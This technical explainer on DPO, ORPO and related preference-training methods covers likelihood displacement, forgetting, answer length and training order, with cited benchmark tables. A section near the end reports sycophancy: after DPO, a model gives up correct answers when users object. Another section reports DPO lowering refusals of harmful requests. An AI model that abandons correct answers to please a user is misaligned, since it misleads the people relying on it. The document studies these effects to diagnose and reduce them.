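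A model can improve even as the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fall, as happened with the DPO variant in *AIPO* (2024). The paper still added an SFT term to keep the model's output from changing too abruptly, citing Meta's Llama 3 report as a precedent.

### ORPO: one loss from the base model onwards

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, went further and removed the separate SFT stage. They began with the same weakness of SFT that Pang and colleagues saw. When they trained a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen answers from a preference dataset, the rejected answers became more probable as well. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a penalty for this to the SFT loss:

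loss = −log p(y_w|x) − λ · log σ( log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x) )

The probability p here is adjusted for length. *RainbowPO* (2024) writes it as

p(y|x) = exp( log π_θ(y|x) / |y| )

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of the answer. The odds are p / (1 − p), so a p of 0.5 gives odds of 1 and a p of 0.8 gives odds of 4. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the preference term. Hong and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models.

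In the DPO example from earlier, the policy gave the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −41. With lengths of 40 and 60 tokens, p is 0.368 for the chosen answer and 0.505 for the rejected one, and the log-odds are −0.541 and 0.020. The SFT term is 1.0 and the preference term is 1.013 before weighting, so with λ = 0.1 the ORPO loss is 1.101. DPO gives this pair a positive margin because the chosen answer's log-probability has risen relative to the rejected one's since the start of training. ORPO uses only the current odds, which are lower for the chosen answer, so it treats the pair as wrongly ranked.

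In DPO, the reference model keeps the policy close to a model that already writes good answers. ORPO starts from a base model, which isn't yet worth staying close to, so it leaves the reference out. Its SFT term partly replaces the reference by pulling the model towards the chosen answers throughout training.

The penalty also has to be mild, because the model is still learning to write such answers and the rejected ones contain much that it needs to learn. Hong and colleagues chose odds over plain probabilities for this reason. Suppose p is 0.5 for the chosen answer and the preference term requires a difference of 1 between the two answers. With log-odds, p for the rejected answer has to fall to 0.27. With log-probabilities, it has to fall to 0.18, or to 0.003 if they are multiplied by a β of 0.2, as in DPO.

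ORPO saves some compute because it needs two forward passes per pair instead of DPO's four, by Hong and colleagues' count. The backward passes remain, so the total in the earlier operation count falls by a quarter, from 16NL to 12NL. ORPO also removes the separate SFT run, although that run may have trained the model on a larger dataset than the preference pairs.

### Does ORPO match SFT followed by DPO?

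The first results were promising. On AlpacaEval 2, the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 scored 6.35 percent with ORPO and 0.78 percent with SFT followed by DPO. Mistral 7B reached 11.33 percent with ORPO, slightly above Zephyr's 10.99. But some baselines were weak. After the researchers' own SFT and DPO runs, Llama 2 7B produced output that could not be evaluated, which suggests a problem with the settings or data. On small OPT models, a reward model scored ORPO's outputs above DPO's 71 percent of the time at 1.3 billion parameters but only 42 percent of the time at 125 million.

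Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B using UltraFeedback for both SFT and preferences, and tuned each method.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 |
| ORPO from the base model | 14.8 |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 |

Moving SFT into its own stage raised ORPO's score by more than nine points and brought it level with DPO, although DPO was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard (17.5 against 15.3). So the odds ratio works well as a preference loss, but combining it with SFT in one stage removed much of the benefit for this model.

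The SFT term hurt performance here but improved it in Pang and colleagues' experiment. The source of the chosen answers is a plausible reason, though the two experiments also differ in task, model and loss. UltraFeedback's answers came from many other models, so imitating them may have limited the model's performance. ORPO's preference term also raises the probability of the chosen answer by itself, so a second term for that purpose is less necessary.

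ORPO is still reasonable for a quick experiment or a very small budget, when one dataset has to serve both stages. For a model that will be deployed, the extra SFT run is usually worth the small amount of compute it takes.

### Alternating between SFT and DPO

ORPO and the combined DPO loss need preference pairs whose chosen answers also serve as the SFT answers. Alternating training works with two unrelated datasets. It is meant to keep the model from forgetting, since a model trained on one objective after the other can lose some of what it learned first.

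Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, proved that this can be a lasting problem. For a simplified model and data constructed for the purpose, sequential training ends at a fixed distance from the best compromise between the two losses, however long each stage lasts. They propose two methods that avoid this. ALRIGHT picks one of the two objectives at random for each update:

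```python
for step in range(total_steps):
    if random() < lam:                    # lam = share of DPO updates
        loss = dpo_loss(policy, ref, next(pair_loader))
    else:
        loss = sft_loss(policy, next(sft_loader))
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
```

On average, this minimizes λ times the DPO loss plus 1 − λ times the SFT loss, and for the same simplified model the distance from the best compromise shrinks towards zero. MAXRIGHT estimates how far each loss is from the lowest value it could reach alone, multiplies the DPO gap by λ and the SFT gap by 1 − λ, and updates on the loss with the larger weighted gap. This requires separate estimates of the two minimum losses, but checking the gaps only every few steps reduces the computation during training.

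Fernando and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA, using GPT-4's answers to Alpaca prompts for SFT and Anthropic's human preference data for DPO. They gave DPO a quarter, half or three quarters of the training and SFT the rest, and the table gives the range over these three splits. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The win rate is against answers in the preference data, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

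| Method | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 72.7–73.2% | 57.2–65.6% |
| Both losses in every update | 72.3–73.5% | 81.9–88.4% |
| ALRIGHT | 72.7–75.5% | 85.8–88.3% |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4–74.2% | 83.8–86.6% |

The win rates rose by about 20 to 30 points, while the MMLU differences were small and inconsistent. But the sequential procedure the paper analyzes runs DPO before SFT, the reverse of the usual order. If the Llama comparison also used that order, the low win rates are largely due to SFT undoing the effects of DPO. They would then be a reason not to run SFT after DPO, but weaker evidence for replacing the usual SFT followed by DPO.

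Using both losses in every update took up to 58 percent longer than sequential training. Fernando and colleagues attribute the extra time to building two computational graphs at once. A developer can avoid holding both graphs in memory by running the backward pass for one loss, then for the other, before updating the weights, but each update still has to process two batches.

Alternating training is also difficult in practice because both objectives share one optimizer. The published recipes in the settings section used an SFT learning rate at least ten times the DPO rate. The DPO updates may be far too large at the SFT rate, and the model may learn little from the SFT data at the DPO rate. AdamW's running averages also mix gradients from the two losses. Alternation therefore makes more sense for a model that is already fine-tuned and needs some SFT data to preserve its skills, because a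 low learning rate then suits both objectives.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists two other remedies. One is to average the weights from before and after preference training, though merging models this way didn't reduce forgetting in the paper's own experiments. The other, unified fine-tuning (UFT), trains on instruction examples and preference data with a single objective based on an implicit reward.

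### Can preferences enter during pretraining?

Preferences can shape a model before post-training, but in a different form. Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared several ways to do this on small, GPT-2-sized models. They automatically scored the training text for faults such as toxic language, personal information and badly formatted code. The most successful method was conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" tag before each piece of text and otherwise keeps the next-token loss. The model still learns from the bad text but associates it with the bad tag, so users start generation with the good tag to steer the model away from it.

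Conditional training reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten and preserved performance on other tasks. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback. The work came out shortly before DPO, so it includes no comparison with DPO.

DPO fits pretraining poorly because pretraining text doesn't come as pairs of answers to the same prompt. Someone would have to generate and rank alternatives. If GPT-4o's ratings cost 4 cents per prompt, as estimated earlier, rating answers to one prompt for each of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents would cost nearly $400 million, not including the cost of generating the answers.

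There is also no useful reference model at the start of pretraining. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, any particular 100-token answer has a probability of about 10^−500. Reweighting such a distribution by reward can't produce fluent text. An intermediate checkpoint would be a better reference, but the model still has to change a great deal during the rest of pretraining, and DPO's reference term would penalize that change.

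The main obstacle is that a model gets only one judgment from each pair in DPO, while in next-token prediction it learns grammar, facts and styles of reasoning from every token of the text. DPO would also take about a third more operations per token in pretraining, the stage that already uses the most compute.

Filtering, tagging and adding good examples avoid these difficulties because they change the training text but keep the next-token loss. Developers can use them in pretraining or midtraining and still run DPO once the model can write answers worth comparing.

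## What does DPO change in a fine-tuned model?

DPO usually improves a fine-tuned model's scores in chat, mathematics and code, sometimes with data that would make the model worse if used for more SFT. It can also make good answers less probable, weaken skills that the preference pairs barely cover, and make the model quicker to abandon a correct answer when a user objects.

### What DPO adds that more SFT does not

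SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers made the Olmo 3 reasoning model worse, but DPO with those answers as the chosen half of preference pairs made it better. Ettinger and colleagues compared the two uses on a 7B development checkpoint, with Qwen3 0.6B's answers as the rejected half of the pairs. The table shows the average of ten benchmarks and four of the individual scores. LiveCodeBench tests programming.

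| Training | Average | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 61.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

More SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven and lowered three.

The researchers conjecture that the Qwen answers were weaker than those the model had already seen in SFT, so imitating them no longer helped. Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2 on these benchmarks, so even a much better model's answers can be bad SFT data. The experiment also fits other explanations, such as that switching to another model's style of reasoning did some of the damage.

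DPO also seems to have done more than make the model consistent. On the AIME problems, the DPO model did better than the SFT model even on pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts at a problem is right. If training had only made the model's occasional successes more frequent, its single-attempt score would have risen, but its pass@32 would barely have changed.

### Score changes from SFT to DPO

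The next table gives scores before and after the DPO stage for two finished 32B models. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores include a correction for length.

| Benchmark | Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | Olmo 3 32B Think |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.4 → 86.6 | 95.6 → 95.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 → 23.3 | 66.2 → 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 → 49.6 | 75.8 → 81.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 30.6 → 51.1 | 70.5 → 74.5 |
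| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 → 69.7 | 69.1 → 78.6 |
| MMLU | 79.0 → 81.9 | 85.3 → 85.2 |
| IFEval | 87.7 → 87.3 | 83.9 → 80.6 |
| Safety | 92.1 → 88.9 | 64.8 → 65.3 |

The Instruct model gained far more, partly because it had more room to improve. Some of its gain in mathematics may come from writing out more steps, since the developers found that limiting answer length in the preference data lowered maths scores. The 7B Instruct model's safety score rose slightly, from 89.5 to 89.9, so the fall in safety isn't a general effect of the recipe.

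### How the loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so both answers can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more. Take the pair from the earlier worked example, with β = 0.1, and suppose that training ends here:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference | −42 | −38 |
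| Log-probability after training | −50 | −60 |
| Log-ratio | −8 | −22 |
| Implicit reward | −0.8 | −2.2 |

The margin is 1.4, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.220. Training has succeeded on this pair by the measure it optimizes, but the chosen answer is now about 3,000 times less probable than before.

For a 40-token answer, a drop of 8 in log-probability lowers each token's probability by only about 18 percent on average. But the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so whatever probability these two answers lost has gone to answers outside the pair, and the DPO loss doesn't control which ones.

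*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement. It calls displacement benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test pairs as well as training pairs. In experiments with the small model Pythia-410M, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that probability became concentrated on outputs the model was already confident in.

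### Why similar answers cause it

Displacement can occur even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-token answers. Razin and colleagues showed this with a prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

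The cause is how a model scores tokens. Its last layer has a vector for every token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far. To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors share, including most of their negative meaning.

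An invented example with two-number vectors shows the result. The first number stands for agreement and the second for emphasis. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.2, −1), and one step in that direction has these effects:

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0) | −0.20 | 90% | 86.7% |
| Never | (−1.2, 1) | −1.24 | 1% | 0.3% |
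| Yes | (1, 0) | +0.20 | 9% | 12.9% |

The DPO step makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended. But "Never" is slightly more negative than "No", so moving the model away from "Never" also moves it towards agreement and makes "Yes" more likely.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. Let H_w be the sum of the model's hidden states over the chosen answer and H_l the sum over the rejected one. Then

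CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

A higher CHES score means the two answers are more similar, and it predicts more displacement. To test this, the researchers ran DPO on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The sets had exactly the same order by score as by displacement, and in the sets with low scores the chosen answers became more probable. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict displacement.

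Explanations of how DPO changes an answer's likelihood still differ. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several papers attribute unwanted changes to similar answers but measure similarity in different ways. In the analysis in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), by contrast, a DPO step makes an answer more likely if it wins more often than the current model predicts, and less likely if it wins less often.

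### When displacement makes a model less safe

The same problem appeared when Razin and colleagues tried to train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and the researchers ranked refusals above compliant answers. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent.

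The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70 percent of the prompts both answers were refusals. DPO then lowered the probability of one refusal to favour the other, and the probability moved to answers that complied. On-policy data carries this risk in general, because two samples from the same model are often nearly the same.

DPO raised refusal rates when the researchers kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals but raised them less. Computing the scores takes one forward pass over the dataset. For a task like this one, a simpler filter would be to drop pairs in which both answers refuse or both comply, since these tended to have the highest scores.

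### Changing the loss

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) changes the loss itself and traces displacement to the KL penalty. If t is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, the answer adds t · log t to the penalty, weighted by its reference probability. This term is lowest at t = 1/e, about 0.37, not at t = 1. Summed over all possible answers, the penalty is still lowest when the policy matches the reference, because the probabilities must add up to 1. But the paper proves that a penalty covering only the answers in the dataset leads to exactly the same DPO loss. With that narrower penalty, the best policy cuts every answer in the dataset to at most 37 percent of its reference probability, provided some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

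An alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that is lowest at t = 1, where an answer's probability is unchanged. In practice, it divides β by t for each answer, so an answer that has lost half its probability gets twice the β.

They compared the two losses by training Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging the summaries against those of the starting model:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
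|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass over the training data, 99.63 percent kept losing it in each of the next three passes with DPO, compared with 4.21 percent with SquaredPO. But neither method improved much on the starting model, and after one pass they scored almost the same on standard chat benchmarks. SquaredPO therefore mainly protects against training for too long, which a developer can also avoid by stopping after one pass.

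*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why a model can improve while its chosen answers lose probability. After DPO, most token log-probabilities in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in each answer had typically dropped by about 10, making it about 22,000 times less probable. A few tokens can therefore account for much of the drop in an answer's total log-probability, while the rest of the answer remains about as likely as before.

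Their remedy, N-DPO, uses length-normalized probabilities and penalizes any change in the two answers' combined probability. The penalty is

λ · ( log(combined probability under the policy / combined probability under the reference) )²

where λ sets its strength. The rejected answer can still lose probability, but the chosen answer then has to gain some. Im and colleagues compared this with plain DPO, DPO with an SFT term, and DPOP, an older variant that discourages drops in the chosen answer's probability. All runs used UltraFeedback. "Other tests" is the average change from the starting model on seven benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

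| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3.1 8B: other tests | Mistral 7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.84 | – | 18.17 | – |
| DPO | 21.72 | −3.25 | 23.66 | −2.80 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 4.12 | +0.53 | 20.11 | +3.88 |
| DPOP | 15.92 | +1.38 | 18.22 | +0.81 |
| N-DPO | 24.97 | +3.04 | 25.48 | −0.98 |

N-DPO gave the best chat scores for both models. The SFT term helped Mistral on the other tests but greatly lowered Llama's chat score, so keeping the chosen answers probable isn't enough to make a model good. As with ORPO, the cause may be that the model learns to imitate UltraFeedback's answers.

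### Forgetting

The other tests in that comparison also measure forgetting. Plain DPO lowered the average score by 3.25 points for Llama, 2.80 for Mistral and 1.58 for a third model, OLMo 7B. The changes differed widely between tests. Llama's score rose by 4.71 points on MMLU but fell by 9.55 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and by 9.51 on the easier of two sets of school science questions.

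DPO doesn't always cause this much forgetting. It raised the MMLU score of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct by 2.9 points, with preference pairs that covered mathematics, code and science as well as chat. Im and colleagues chose their settings by chat performance alone, which may have favoured runs that changed the models more.

### Weaker instruction following

Both Olmo 3 Think models were worse after DPO at following precise instructions, such as a required word count or format. The 7B model's IFEval score fell from 77.9 to 75.9. The 32B model's score fell by 3.3 points in one of the developers' comparisons and by 1.4 in another. Scores on IFBench, a similar test with constraints the developers hadn't used during development, fell by 1.7 and 2.6 points.

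The pairs may be the reason. Qwen3 32B beat Qwen3 0.6B by 76 points on one coding benchmark but by only 25 on IFEval, the smallest gap among the ten tests in the 7B experiment. A rejected answer therefore often followed the instructions about as well as the chosen one, so the model learned little about following instructions from such pairs.

The type of preference pair clearly affected the Instruct model's IFEval score. On a 7B development checkpoint, DPO with only the Qwen pairs lowered the score from 83.2 to 78.6. Adding pairs ranked by GPT-4.1 raised it to 83.0.

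### Longer answers

Preference training often makes a model's answers longer, because the preferred answer in a pair tends to be the longer one. Ettinger and colleagues report that answers became significantly longer after training on unfiltered pairs. Their own testers almost always preferred the model trained with a 100-token limit on the difference in length between the two answers in a pair.

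DPO can make a model's answers longer, and benchmarks can hide this change or even give longer answers higher scores. AlpacaEval 2 reports both a raw win rate and a length-corrected one. When Im and colleagues ran DPO on OLMo 7B, the raw rate rose from 2.92 to 8.12 and the corrected rate from 4.50 to 8.96. The raw rate grew much faster, which suggests the answers became longer as well as better. For Llama 3.1 8B, the raw rate fell slightly while the corrected rate rose, so DPO doesn't lengthen answers in every case.

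### Giving in to the user

Sycophantic agreement means abandoning a correct answer because the user disagrees. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured it at each training stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged each answer with 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?"

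The model switched to a wrong answer in 12.5 percent of cases after SFT and 31.6 percent after DPO. The later reinforcement learning left the rate at 33.0 percent. To find the cause, the researchers trained the SFT checkpoint on different parts of the preference data:

| Training after SFT | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on Qwen3 32B over 0.6B only | 38.1% |
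| DPO on the same Qwen pairs with the labels swapped | 0.6% |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |

The pairs contain almost no examples of this behaviour. Only 4 percent are conversations with several turns, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was the chosen one only 10.6 percent of the time. Attempts to find and remove the pairs responsible made little difference, even when as many as 60,000 were removed.

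The behaviour of the models that wrote the answers predicted the result. Qwen3 32B gave in to 13.6 percent of objections and Qwen3 0.6B to 0.6 percent. Across 15 DPO runs with different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the pair's rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. The Olmo model apparently picked up the larger model's tendency from small differences spread across the whole dataset.

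DPO doesn't always have this effect. Tülu 3 8B was trained on judged pairs from many models, and the rate at which it gave in fell from 11.4 to 7.0 percent after DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced its answers with Qwen pairs, the rate rose to 27.0 percent. Swapping the labels isn't a good fix either. The model trained that way lost 17 points on MMLU, partly because its long answers exceeded the test's token limit.

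The test has two limits. When the user named a wrong answer, the Olmo model changed its answer about 97 percent of the time both before and after DPO, so the increase applies to vaguer objections. Because every first answer was right, a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

Using fewer pairs would reduce the problem but also lose some of the benefit. The rate was 14.3 percent with 10,000 Qwen pairs and 31.1 percent with 75,000. In the Olmo 3 experiments, chat and logic scores kept improving up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

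### What to compare before and after DPO

A developer should run the SFT and DPO checkpoints on the same prompts, with the same template, sampling settings and length limit. These comparisons cover the changes above:

| Compare | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of chosen answers in held-out pairs, including the largest drop for a single token | Likelihood displacement |
| New answers from both checkpoints, judged side by side in random order | A higher margin without better answers |
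| Average answer length and the share of answers that reach the limit | Wordiness or endless output |
| Benchmarks for skills that the pairs barely cover | Forgetting |
| Tests with exact constraints on format or length | Weaker instruction following |
| Refusals of harmful requests and of harmless ones | Lost safety or excessive caution |
| Objections to right answers and corrections of wrong ones | Sycophancy or stubbornness |

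Log-probabilities are worth measuring several times during the run. In a vision-language model, *ACPO* (2026) found that the chosen answers' implicit reward rose briefly under DPO and then fell steadily, so an early check could have missed the decline.

Small score changes may be noise. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same models several times and found a typical standard deviation of 0.88 points on IFEval and 0.22 on MMLU. The difference between two single runs varies about 1.4 times as much, so a one-point fall on IFEval could easily be chance, while the same fall on MMLU probably isn't. They chose the final Instruct DPO model using scores, answer length and their own reading of each candidate checkpoint's answers to a set of informal questions.

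## Does DPO come before reinforcement learning, after it, or not at all?

Developers who publish their recipes and use both methods usually run DPO before reinforcement learning. Llama 4 is an exception, with DPO at the end. Many developers of reasoning models leave DPO out. The best direct evidence comes from the 7B version of Olmo 3 Think, which did better when DPO came before reinforcement learning than when its developers skipped DPO. They didn't test DPO afterwards, so the evidence on that order is indirect.

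### Published pipelines

| Model | Date | Stages after the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 2023 | SFT, DPO |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | Reinforcement learning only |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Light SFT, reinforcement learning, light DPO |
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct | 2025 | SFT, DPO, RLVR with some judged chat |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | 2025 | RLVR only |
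| Mellum 2 | May 2026 | SFT, RLVR |
| Instella-MoE | September 2026 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning on instruction following, distillation |

Meta gives Llama 4's training order in its announcement of the models, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate reinforcement learning runs for Mellum 2's Instruct and Thinking versions, each starting from that version's own SFT checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues trained the RL-Zero models directly from the Olmo 3 base model to study how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning. They cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero as a prominent earlier model of this kind.

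Researchers often treat DPO as optional for reasoning models. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) calls it an optional stage between SFT and RLVR, and *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) calls SFT followed by RLVR the conventional route. According to Ettinger and colleagues, developers of most recent reasoning models left out preference training because they saw it mainly as a way to match human tastes. They name SmolLM3 as an exception.

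The table covers only developers who describe their training. In the Instella-MoE report, Liu and colleagues note that the training methods behind closed models such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro remain opaque. They also list Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.8-Max and Mistral Large 3 among recent open-weight models, and say that most such releases document their full recipe only partly or not at all. The most capable models may therefore use different orders from the ones in the table.

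### Olmo 3's test of DPO before RLVR

Ettinger and colleagues ran RLVR for 1,000 steps on the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think 7B, once directly and once after DPO. The table compares both results with those of the SFT and DPO checkpoints. AGI Eval contains exam questions, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and HumanEvalPlus contains programming tasks.

| Benchmark | SFT | SFT, DPO | SFT, RLVR | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
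|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| AGI Eval | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| HumanEvalPlus | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
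| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| **Average** | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points and RLVR alone added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, nearly the sum of their separate gains. DPO gave the larger gain even though it takes far less compute.

With DPO first, the model scored higher on eight of the ten benchmarks after reinforcement learning. It scored lower on ZebraLogic, by 0.2 points, and on IFEval, by 0.5. Ettinger and colleagues write that the SFT model never overtook the DPO model after reinforcement learning, which isn't quite true of these two scores, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

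Reinforcement learning barely improved scores on AlpacaEval, where the DPO model kept its lead over the SFT model. On OMEGA, a set of maths problems that the training targeted directly, both models finished at about the same level. On AIME 2025, the DPO model was hard to improve further, and the SFT model almost caught up. So on some tasks with checkable answers, DPO may only give the model a head start.

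The overall advantage of 2.2 points is also less certain than it looks in the table. Each model was evaluated only once, and without GPQA the advantage falls to 1.6 points. A longer RLVR run might also have narrowed it. The 32B Think model was still improving when its developers stopped training it after 2,300 steps.

The result also depends on the preference data. The developers designed these pairs to improve reasoning, so DPO on ordinary chat preferences might prepare a model less well for reinforcement learning.

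### Why DPO might help the next stage

Ettinger and colleagues explain the result through pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

RLVR needs some successes to learn from. With the method used for Olmo 3, a prompt affects the weights only if its eight answers get different rewards. When each reward is 1 or 0, the chance of this is

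1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that the eight answers get different rewards |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |

If DPO raises the success rate on a hard problem from 0.1 to 1 percent, the problem contributes to RLVR almost ten times as often. The score on a benchmark that allows one attempt would hardly change, but pass@32 would rise from 3 to 28 percent. DPO did raise Olmo's pass@32 on the AIME problems, as the previous section described. Earlier studies cited by Ettinger and colleagues suggest that, under certain conditions, RLVR mainly helps a model solve on the first attempt what it could already solve within many attempts. A model with a higher pass@k therefore gives RLVR more successes to reinforce.

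The main worry about running DPO first is that it makes a model's answers less varied. Entropy measures this variety. For one token, it is the probability-weighted average of −log p over the possible tokens, where p is a token's probability. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and one with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent has an entropy of 0.33. When entropy is low, the eight answers to a prompt tend to resemble one another, so they are more likely to be all correct or all wrong.

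DPO lowered the entropy of the Olmo model. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found the same tendency in models based on Mistral and Llama, whose probabilities for the first token of an answer became more concentrated with each stage from SFT to DPO to RLVR. Confident errors also became more common, with one category growing by up to 13.7 times.

But entropy can fall without the model solving fewer problems. Suppose a model chooses at random among ten approaches to a problem, and only one works. If DPO removes six of the approaches that don't work, entropy falls from 2.30 to 1.39, while the success rate rises from 10 to 25 percent and pass@8 rises from 57 to 90 percent. If DPO instead removes the approach that works, RLVR has nothing to reinforce. The Olmo results fit the first case, since pass@k rose while entropy fell.

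### DPO first: a cheap improvement before costly sampling

Reinforcement learning spends most of its compute on generating answers, so it makes sense to improve the model first with a method like DPO that doesn't generate any during training. Tülu 3's developers saw one benefit when they ran RLVR on grade-school maths from an SFT checkpoint and a DPO checkpoint. Both runs reached the same reward on the training problems, but at the same penalty for moving away from the starting model, the SFT model had to move further. The stronger starting model also usually did better on test problems.

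In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) also puts DPO after SFT and before reinforcement learning for agents that use tools.

Another advantage is that reinforcement learning can repair some of the damage DPO does. The table shows IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 scores after SFT, after DPO, and at the end of training:

| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
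| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 83.9 → 80.6 → 93.8 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 69.1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |
| Instella-MoE | 81.5 → 77.1 → 83.7 | 40.9 → 46.8 → 45.8 |

DPO lowered the IFEval score of four of the five models, but all five ended above their SFT scores. A program can check whether an answer has the required length or format, so RLVR is well suited to teaching models to meet such requirements.

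Meta gives the main objection to this order. While developing Llama 4, its researchers concluded that SFT and DPO can constrain a model too much, so that it explores less during reinforcement learning and ends up less accurate, especially in reasoning, coding and mathematics. For Maverick, they removed more than half of the SFT data because other Llama models had labeled it easy. For the much larger Behemoth, which was still in training when it was announced, they removed 95 percent.

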